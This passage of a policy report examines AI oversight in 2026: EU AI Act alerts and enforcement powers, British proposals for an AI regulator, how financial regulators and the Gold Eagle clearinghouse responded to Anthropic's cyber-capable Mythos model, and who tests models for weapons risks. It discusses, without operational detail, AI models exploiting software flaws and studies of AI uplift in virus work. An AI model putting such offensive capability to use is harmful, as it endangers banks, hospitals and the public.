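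But the panel depends on the AI Office for most of what it might learn from a company. A panel member who wants the Commission to demand documents must be appointed rapporteur, the person in charge of a task, and have the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two colleagues may see the documents. Most members who vote on an alert may therefore have to trust these three people's description of confidential evidence.

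The rules on pay may also discourage alerts. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently work unpaid. Members are busy, and persuading thirty others to vote for an alert could take weeks. The panel's rules can allow voting by a "silence procedure", under which a proposal usually passes if nobody objects. This might speed up the process, although an alert still needs a majority.

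The rules also do not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert, though they do require reasons when it refuses a request for documents. An office that is short of staff, or worried about a trade dispute with Washington, could close an inconvenient alert without telling the panel why. Writing a short explanation would take the office very little work.

No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The panel may have sent one confidentially, since the list of documents its secretariat must publish does not mention alerts by name. The panel has also had little time to send one, because the Commission announced its 60 members on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

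Two weeks is quick by EU standards, but a hospital may need to fix a flaw within hours. The alert can start an investigation of a developer, but potential victims would need a faster warning from someone else.

### What the Commission can order

After an alert, or on its own initiative, the Commission can use the powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint panel members to do so. It can also tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights, such as a hearing. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

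These powers are much stronger than any the White House has given itself since June. The Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market, at least if it had the evidence to defend that decision in court.

However, a recall cannot reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A company can also misuse or lose control of a model before selling it, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack. An order to withdraw a model from sale does little about one still in the laboratory, although Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle.

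Geography also limits what the law can do. The EU would struggle to apply its law to a model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 is, even though someone could steal the model and use it to attack a European company.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By the end of August 2026, it had asked companies for information about their safety and security measures. By 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, which it had not named, according to Arab 48. A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

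The EU AI Act also covers Chinese companies. The American framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, but under the Act a developer that publishes its weights still has the duties for systemic risk, even if the licence is open. A Chinese company that would have ignored a letter from a foreign testing institute has a good reason to answer the European Commission, because it wants European customers.

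The requests do not show whether the system can stop a dangerous model. That will become clearer when the Commission doubts one of the answers. Testing a company's precautions is much harder than reading its account of them, and defending a recall against a company with excellent lawyers is harder still.

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The most capable models of late 2026 were all released after August 2025, which limits how much this extra time matters for catastrophic risks.

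A company can show that it complies with the Act by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way.

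### The services that stay outside

The Act's main weakness is that Article 2 leaves national security to the member states. The article also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Intelligence services are therefore not part of the Act's system, and the alert procedure does not require them to tell the AI Office what they know. If the office knew of a dangerous model and a national service knew of a group that wanted one, neither would have a duty to tell the other.

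Defenders of the Act can reply that a developer has to reduce the risk that its model will help someone make a weapon, whether or not intelligence services have identified who might try. Governments were also never likely to give a European office authority over their intelligence services, and insisting on it might have left the EU with no law.

Some secret information can also reach the AI Office. The Office must inform the Board before it acts on an alert, and each government on the Board can ask its own services what they think. The panel's members must follow the EU's rules on classified information, and the Commission has to consider security when it assigns them tasks. An intelligence service may still hesitate to share a source's report with officials from 27 governments. It would probably prefer to tell one trusted ally privately, which wouldn't help the AI Office.

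For cyber threats, the most obvious link is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that ENISA has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, a separate body that also includes academics, companies and civil society groups. ENISA also provides the secretariat for EU-CyCLONe, the network national authorities use to manage large cyber crises. ENISA's staff could therefore connect the people who regulate models with those who respond to attacks.

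But the forum deals with matters such as technical standards and problems in applying the Act. The Commission's rules on alerts mention neither ENISA nor the crisis network. If the panel warned that a model could attack power companies, someone in the AI Office would have to think of calling ENISA, and this view is supposed to replace informal steps like that. The Commission could fix this by requiring the AI Office to send every cyber alert to ENISA on the day it arrives.

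### The British proposal for a single regulator

Britain has debated its own AI law but has not passed one. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". It also criticised the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability to the organisations that use their products.

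That criticism is a problem for the first view, which relies partly on business customers to pressure AI developers. The British committee thought that users are often too weak to apply this pressure and poorly placed to prevent harm. A hospital that buys a chatbot from OpenAI cannot examine how the company trained the model and has little chance of changing the contract.

The new body would oversee AI companies, monitor risks and take complaints, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It could write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. British regulators cannot at present test systems before they reach the market or withdraw risky ones. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the new body would have authority to do both.

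Several of those regulators had argued for a more modest change, a coordinating body rather than a single powerful regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports on a hearing in February, when at least 13 British regulators had responsibilities that touched on AI. Witnesses from the equality, data protection and communications regulators preferred a coordinating body because AI has so many uses and each regulator knows its own field. They also wanted more funding. The equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as equivalent to a 35 per cent cut.

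Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI with medicines, another large and useful industry whose products can do great damage. She said nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator. The comparison suits testing before sale, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, where a medicine has a few approved ones, and one regulator could hardly judge them all. Ludlam and colleagues similarly warn that a single body might impose the same approach on every industry and lack the knowledge to apply it well.

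The case for a single regulator is stronger for AI models than for their uses. Existing regulators already know a good deal about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, which were the committee's main concerns. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the data protection regulator told the committee that the challenges in its own field were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". But no existing regulator is responsible for deciding whether a new model is too capable in virology.

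The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to this narrower design two months later. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, deals directly with frontier AI and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control.

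Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would provide the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. AISI's testers would not have to become inspectors, but companies might still be more guarded if they knew AISI's evidence could lead to a ban. The regulator would need its own right to demand access, or companies could protect themselves by telling AISI less.

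### The government's answer

The government did not accept the human rights committee's main proposals. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government did not commit in its reply to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a legal basis for AISI. It promised to keep the existing framework under review.

Burnham has instead concentrated on an international agreement. At the end of November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, he proposed that developers be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts be able to check how companies manage risks. He hopes the G20, a group of major economies, will agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI.

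This order is defensible because the leading developers are mostly American, and a British ban would not stop them from building a model elsewhere. Companies may also find it easier to follow one set of international rules than twenty national ones. But the G20 cannot fine a company. Even if the summit succeeded, each country would still have to write the duties into its own law, and the Manchester meeting is not until late November 2027. The Commons committee asked ministers not to let the search for an agreement delay protections at home.

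### Why a company might ask for rules

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. Later that month it signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation in an essay. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

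A company that already spends heavily on safety has a reason to want its rivals to do the same. If it alone delays a launch by a month, it may lose customers, but under a common rule its rivals would have to wait too. This is the best evidence that goodwill has limits, because it comes from the companies whose goodwill the voluntary arrangements depend on.

The large companies that support a national law may also have self-interested motives. It could replace the different duties and reporting deadlines that some American states have set, and it might be weaker than the strictest of them. Large companies can also afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small competitors can. Congress should therefore welcome their support without letting them write the details. A useful test of any bill is whether it would let an official stop a release against the developer's wishes.

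### Is the law too slow?

Critics argue that AI changes faster than legislatures can write rules for it, and the EU's timetable supports their argument. The Commission took until March 2025 to adopt rules for the scientific panel and until June 2026 to appoint its members. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect almost 26 months after the Act was adopted. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that a model could complete would have grown about ninefold, even at AISI's first, slower estimate of a doubling every eight months.

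Details in a law can also become outdated. The Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations measures the computing power used to train a model. But AISI has since found that models can do much longer tasks when given more computing power while running. A model below the threshold might therefore be more dangerous than its training suggests. Ludlam and colleagues add that developers keep updating AI after release, so a safety check done at launch may soon no longer apply to the current version.

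The Act has some protection against this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the panel can prompt it to do so with an alert. The broad duties to assess and reduce risks also cover dangers nobody had thought of in 2024. Experts can revise the code of practice without new legislation. In Britain, the Commons committee wants any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment.

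These examples suggest that a law should specify who has which duties and powers, and leave the technical tests to documents that officials can change quickly. The questions of who may demand a model and who may stop its release change slowly, even when models change quickly. This approach risks giving officials wide discretion, so companies need a right of appeal and legislators need to see how officials use their powers.

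Waiting also has risks. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reviews more than three years of British debate and warns that hard questions cannot be put off forever. Backbenchers have introduced private members' bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but these rarely become law without the government's support. If ministers decide after a disaster that they need the power to stop a model, they will have to draft the law in a hurry.

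A short bill could avoid much of the EU's delay. Parliament could first give a regulator the power to demand access to the most capable models and to pause their release, and leave hiring software and facial recognition for later. The human rights committee's proposals would take much longer to draft, because they cover the whole AI industry and would need a public consultation on what to ban. Even under the short bill, the new regulator would have to compete for staff with AISI and the companies it inspects.

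## Can sectoral regulators handle a cyber threat from AI?

Finance is the easiest test for the view that existing regulators should keep their powers. Regulators have supervised banks closely for decades, and the largest banks employ many security specialists. A regulator that thinks a bank's defences are poor can usually make the bank improve them. If financial regulators could not cope with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the bodies that oversee water or hospitals would probably do worse. Success in finance would be only weak evidence that those other bodies could cope.

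### Why Mythos worried the banks

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Britain's AISI soon found that the model could take over a small, weakly defended company network. None of Anthropic's published examples came from a bank. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

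When a browser has a security flaw, a bank has to wait for the browser's maker to write a fix, and then its staff and customers have to install it. Banks also use a great deal of open-source software, which anyone can read and change and which volunteers often maintain in their spare time. So even a bank with excellent security staff could be exposed by flaws in software it didn't write.

Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given Mythos to a few large technology and finance companies, including JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure the most important systems before other companies released similar models. This gave defenders a head start, but nobody knew how long it would last.

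### Who acted, and how they knew

The US Treasury acted first. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. Those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend.

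The speed was partly luck, because many of the bankers were already in Washington for a meeting of their lobby group. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the same when he confirmed the bankers' meeting with Bessent on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). But the Treasury also had early information. Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials before the release. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had also questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models, according to Horizon.

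Other countries followed over the next few weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | How they knew, if stated | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Bessent and Vance | From the companies | Questioned company heads about the security of their models |
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Anthropic had talked to American officials | Warned the largest banks to prepare |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada | Not stated | Discussed the risk with major banks and financial firms |
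| May | CERT-In, India's computer emergency team | Not stated | Issued a blueprint against AI-assisted attacks |
| 15 May | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and British Treasury | Not stated; they refer firms to the NCSC | Reminded firms what existing rules expect of them |

The RBI's draft guidelines on model risk, from June, would do little about a criminal who attacks a bank with somebody else's model.

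AISI published its findings on Mythos on 13 April, which gave the British authorities a good domestic source. Bloomberg, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Bank of England planned to meet bank and insurance executives that month. But the joint statement from the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury came more than five weeks after the American meeting, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) confirms. If attackers had already obtained the model in April, the statement would have come far too late to serve as a warning.

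### What the financial authorities asked for

Reports of the meeting on 7 April describe a warning but no order to repair anything by a certain date. In banking, a warning is closer to an order than it sounds, because the Federal Reserve has examiners who know the banks' operations well and can ask what a bank did about it. A chief executive who ignored the warning would have had to explain why later.

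Powell's presence also helped because Anthropic was then in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. A warning about Anthropic's model from the Trump administration alone might have looked like part of that dispute. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's participation signalled a concern about the whole financial system. This is an advantage of a regulator that keeps some distance from ministers.

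The British statement is more detailed. According to the FCA, current models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, and do it much faster and at lower cost. It tells firms to make sure their boards understand the risk and their budgets reflect it, especially where they still run systems that the supplier no longer supports. Firms should be able to rank and repair flaws more quickly and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate. They should also limit access to their networks, check suppliers and open-source software, and practise recovering from disruption.

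According to a note at the end, the statement is not meant to introduce new expectations. British financial firms already have to follow rules on operational resilience, which is the ability to keep important services running through a disruption. The authorities used the statement to explain what those rules mean when attackers have better tools, so no board that has read it can plausibly claim ignorance. They did not need a new law to do this, as supporters of existing regulators would predict.

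The statement asks for faster repairs without saying whether a bank should fix a serious flaw in six hours or six days. There are good reasons for caution, since a hasty software update can shut down payments as effectively as a hacker can. But without a target, supervisors will find it hard to tell which banks are too slow.

Regulators can also make banks hold capital against losses from cyberattacks and other operational failures. Banks have sometimes objected that such losses are hard to measure. Capital would help a bank survive an attack but wouldn't fix its vulnerable software.

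### What they could not do

Financial regulators had no control over who got the model. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, so it is hard to know how much the government's wishes mattered. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in June the administration went further and forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order some weeks later. The administration used an export control, which no bank regulator could have imposed.

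The regulators also had no authority over most of the people who would have to write the fixes. The FCA can tell a bank to manage the risk from open-source software, but it can't set a deadline for a volunteer in another country to fix a program. The Bank of England had no power to decide whether a scarce expert should help a bank or a hospital first.

Even within finance, the first warning had limited reach. Regulators consider every bank at the Treasury meeting important to the stability of the global financial system. Small community banks did not attend, though they may use the same browser and operating system and have only three people looking after their computers. Hospitals and water companies were not there either. The United States relied in April on one minister who happened to know whom to call. A standing committee of regulators could have helped, because each member could have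 passed the Treasury's warning on to its own sector within hours.

### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June order had required within 30 days. The Treasury leads it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, whose cyber defence agency, CISA, does much of the technical work. The order also requires the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director and the NSA, according to the passage quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*.

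The clearinghouse is meant to solve a problem that no single regulator can see in full. Suppose that ten companies search the same program with similar AI models. They may find the same flaw and send ten reports to one overworked volunteer, along with a few false alarms. Meanwhile, nobody may notice a different flaw that exposes half the country's hospitals. Gold Eagle is supposed to work as follows:

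1. **Finding flaws.** Government and industry search software with AI, including closed models such as Mythos, and coordinate so that they don't all search the same programs.
2. **Confirming them.** A software tool collects reports, removes duplicates and helps to check that the flaws are real. Reports that meet CISA's standards then open a case in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating repairs.
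3. **Ranking them.** Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent.
4. **Distributing repairs.** The engineers work on fixes, and the clearinghouse tells the organisations that need them.

The last step is the most sensitive because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker. In July the administrators were still building a way to share the flaws without leaking them. CISA and the Treasury released the tool for the second step in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, and said it would supplement private efforts, not replace them.

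Most members of the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse are unknown. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that the White House declined to name the companies, describing them only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* instead reported that developers of open-source AI models were taking part. Open-source software partners and open-source AI developers are easy to confuse, but they do different jobs, since AI models find the flaws and software maintainers have to fix them. Anthropic was expected to join, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

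SC Media also noted that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but mostly does not direct companies to make them, and that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day. By September, the law firm Wiley described the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as Gold Eagle's managers in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Three managers can work well if they agree, but a company with an urgent flaw will want to know which of them decides when they disagree.

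### Results and doubts

At the launch, the White House (2026) stated that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws from several industries. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published how many flaws had been confirmed or how many repairs had reached the organisations that needed them. For now, people can judge the clearinghouse only by its design and security experts' expectations.

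Those experts were mostly sceptical when Cybersecurity Dive questioned them in August for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, pointed out that coordinating searches works only for people who have joined the clearinghouse, and that researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like. She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's searches. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, another security company, thought the worry about false reports was out of date, because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

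The experts liked the fourth step best. A government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell a software maker which of 200 flaws to fix first, and then tell the software's users what to do. Speed matters a lot because attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that, on average, patches arrived seven days after exploits.

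There may be too few analysts to handle the reports. VINCE belongs to a centre at Carnegie Mellon University which, Moussouris said, did not have the money to employ enough of them. Reports could wait for weeks or months, and if an urgent warning would be delayed by a month, phoning the software's maker directly would be better than using a clearinghouse.

People also disagree about whether the Treasury should be in charge. It was the first to react in April, and large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. However, Moussouris argued that researchers and software makers have decades of trust in the Carnegie Mellon centre and working relationships with CISA, but neither with the Treasury. Alex Stamos of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, wanted the government to rebuild CISA, to which Congress had given this role, and thought private companies were already doing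 a good job. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this business, and Chainguard runs its own project for coordinating repairs, so some rivalry may influence their views. Still, the Treasury seems unlikely to be the best judge of flaws in products outside finance, such as hospital scanners.

A finance ministry may also put finance first without meaning to. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* identifies signs of an early emphasis on financial institutions in the Treasury's public statements. That emphasis does no harm when a flaw is in a browser that everyone uses, but it could matter a great deal when the flaw is in equipment that no bank owns, such as the controls for a water pump.

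Security is another concern. Moussouris warned that hackers would see the central store of flaws as a jackpot. In November the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, discovered that someone had gained access to some of its systems. According to Help Net Security's *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (2026), the unit took systems offline and gave affected banks until 30 December to file reports that had been due from 18 November. Nobody has publicly linked this to Gold Eagle or to AI. Still, a company considering whether to give the Treasury details of an unrepaired flaw has reason to ask how the department will store them.

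### The protection for companies that share

Legal risk may also make companies hesitate to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the American immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the government had given few details about how it would protect companies that report a flaw voluntarily. A company might worry most about a flaw it cannot yet fix, because its report could later help someone sue it.

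The only protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits companies' liability when they share information about threats. A senior White House official said in July that without this law the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress has extended the law only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July, the day the White House announced Gold Eagle, for reasons unrelated to software. As a result, the law was days from expiring in early December, and the system for making repairs within hours depended on it.

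Senator Mark Warner told Bessent at a June hearing that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety. Warner's point applies more to the banks' suppliers than to the banks, because supervisors can already press a bank to install a fix, but the clearinghouse doesn't require software companies to write one.

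### Water companies and hospitals

American officials would have trouble repeating the meeting of 7 April for another sector, because too many organisations would need to attend. CISA has estimated that its proposed rule on incident reports would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 critical sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. A few bankers can speak for a large share of American deposits, but many water companies are small and local, so no handful of chief executives could speak for most of them.

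CISA, which coordinates cyber defence across these sectors, is short of staff. According to Stamos, the administration also ended an important arrangement for working with industry and froze many partnerships with the companies that run infrastructure. These losses are hard to repair in an emergency, because new employees need much longer to learn which engineers at a power company can be reached at short notice than to learn what a flaw does.

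CISA's power to give orders is also narrow. In October it gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with four flaws in products from Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Ahsay, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). The order set a clear deadline, which the British statement does not, but for private hospitals and city water companies it was only advice. CISA set the deadline because attackers were already using the flaws, so even an agency that met it might have been too late.

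The same case shows why small organisations struggle. Palo Alto Networks had no workaround for the flaw in its software, and customers with old, unsupported versions had to upgrade to a newer version first. Cisco warned that attackers might have erased evidence of their intrusion, so customers also had to search records kept outside the affected device. A large bank has staff for this work, but a rural hospital may have one technician who also handles routine IT support.

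Industrial equipment is harder still, because an operator often can't install a fix at all. A water company may then need advice on what to disconnect or how to run a pump by hand, and a banking expert could offer little help. A sectoral regulator's knowledge matters more here than in finance, but so do its staff and budget.

Gold Eagle could make up for some of this weakness. WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it is taking part and will pass on what its members can use. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks small operators and local governments could gain the most, since they can't find vulnerabilities themselves. He may be right about the warnings, but the clearinghouse does not send technicians to help utilities act on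 them.

Central supervision does not guarantee security either. CISA can set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to repair flaws, yet the autumn's breaches reached the Department of Agriculture as well as FinCEN. The causes are not public, and an attacker with a stolen password does not need an unrepaired flaw, so the breaches do not show that the deadlines failed. The deadlines may also have prevented other breaches.

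### How typical finance is

On their own, financial authorities quickly reached the most important firms, explained the danger to people who could pay to address it, and used rules already in force. In the United States a minister called the meeting, but the central bank helped make the warning credible and had examiners who could follow it up. This supports the case for leaving powers with regulators who know their industry.

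Financial regulators could not manage the steps that involved people outside finance. Someone else had to negotiate with Anthropic, get fixes from software makers and compare a bank's needs with a hospital's. India's design assigns that comparison to a committee, while the United States gave much of it to the Treasury. The American choice allowed a faster start, but a committee that included regulators would probably be fairer to sectors without an equivalent of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

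Finance is unusual in having rich firms, experienced supervisors and a few institutions that matter more than all the rest. If a government held a similar meeting to April's for its water companies, they would hear the warning but lack the money to act on it and the supervisors to follow up. In sectors like water, more staff at CISA or its equivalent would probably help more than another committee.

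The case is also weak evidence of how well the regulators performed, because there is no public record of the warnings preventing a major attack with Mythos. The regulators may have done well, or they may not have faced the attack they feared. Repair times would be a better measure. A government could choose ten serious flaws in widely used software and record, for each sector, how many days passed before 90 per cent of the affected organisations had installed the fix or disconnected the system. If hospitals with a good regulator took as long as hospitals without one, the regulator's powers would matter less than the hospitals' budgets.

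Moussouris asked the Treasury to record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". With a baseline, officials could compare repair times before and after July 2026, and compare members of Gold Eagle with similar organisations that did not join. Members would probably be more careful to begin with, so the second comparison would make the clearinghouse look more effective than it was unless officials adjusted for that difference.

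An exercise could test how warnings reach each sector and how officials assign scarce engineers, which repair times don't show. Officials could invent a flaw in a program that banks, hospitals and water companies all use, tell only the clearinghouse, and record when each sector hears of it and from whom. They should run the exercise on a weekend, with too few engineers to help every sector at once, so that somebody has to decide which sector waits.

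## Weapons risks and the dispute over civilian or classified testing

Sectoral regulators can do much less about weapons than about cyberattacks, because someone who used an AI model to make a biological virus would probably not work in any regulated industry. The response would also be slower, because a vaccine or antidote takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

Each American agency that could stop such a person controls a different step. The health and agriculture departments oversee laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs. The Energy Department has the nuclear weapons laboratories, customs officers inspect what enters the country, the FBI investigates suspects, and the Pentagon prepares to protect its troops. Any one of them might see only a part of the plan that looks innocent on its own, such as an order for laboratory equipment.

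The danger from weapons instructions is also harder to judge. Testers can run a cyberattack on a copy of a network to see whether it works, but they cannot responsibly check instructions for a weapon by making one, and international treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. Testers therefore rely on harmless substitutes and the judgement of specialists, some of whose knowledge is secret.

### How much help a novice gets

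The most careful experiment so far found that the AI models of 2025 gave novices little benefit. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

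That is about four people compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

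The trial's result is compatible with AISI's finding that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol with a model's help, though AISI's finding sounds much more alarming. Writing a plan takes knowledge, which a chatbot can supply, but carrying it out also takes practical skill. The trial also measured the effect on ordinary novices, while governments have more reason to worry about unusually capable people or groups with money and some training. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, so the reassuring result may already be out of date.

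Developers' own findings also depend on who is using the model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true, since a model may save a skilled team months of work without helping it invent anything new. But Anthropic both set the threshold and judged the result, which is a good reason for a government to check the finding.

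### How the United States divided the testing

President Biden's administration tried to settle who should do this checking in October 2024. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), developers would deal mainly with the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, as CAISSI was then called. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, including tests for biological and chemical risks. Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields:

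- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks, using secret data where necessary.
- The NSA would test whether models could speed up cyberattacks.
- For biological and chemical risks, the Energy Department would provide secure facilities in a pilot project, while the Department of Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help to interpret the results.

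The memorandum treated biology more cautiously than the other two fields. It gave the NSA and NNSA 120 days to develop their tests. For biology and chemistry, it gave the departments 210 days just to write a plan for classified tests. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. A foreign government that learned of secret American experiments on how AI could help make a virus might not believe they were defensive.

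All of these deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025, so the full design was never likely to be carried out, but parts of it were. CSET describes work by the Commerce Department's institute and the national laboratories that uses classified data to assess chemical and biological risks, under a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. NNSA has also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

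Nuclear weapons risks are the easiest to assign to an agency, because the Energy Department holds the secrets, employs the scientists and helps in an emergency. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) describes an upgrade to the system that the department's nuclear emergency teams use to read radiation sensors in real time. A warning from the department's testers would therefore not have to leave the department to reach those teams.

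In biology, the relevant people work in different places. A university virologist may know most about whether a model's advice would work, an intelligence officer may know who wants it, and a health official would have to prepare hospitals. The 2024 memorandum gave the health department a role in developing medical countermeasures and other biosecurity tools, but did not put it in charge of testing commercial models.

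### What covers biology since June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 does not fill this gap, because its classified test measures only cyber capability. Three days later he signed NSPM-11, which rescinded Biden's memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum was outdated and had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". That might explain dropping its passages on discrimination and bias, but it is not a reason to avoid testing whether models can help with nerve agents.

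The public text of NSPM-11 assigns no one to test models for biological, chemical or nuclear risks. It does call for officials to plan an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The White House addressed the memorandum to the secretaries of energy and homeland security, among others, but not to those of commerce, health or agriculture. Its classified annex may divide the work on weapons risks, but a health official without clearance to read it could not use it to find out whom to call.

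| Risk | Who would test under the 2024 memorandum | What is publicly known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA, with secret data | NNSA has tested Anthropic's models; NSPM-11's public text gives it no such task |
| Biological and chemical, open tests | The Commerce Department's institute | Voluntary agreements with developers; no published assessments since June |
| Biological and chemical, classified tests | Energy Department facilities, with Homeland Security's advice | The institute and the laboratories have worked together; no public order names a lead |
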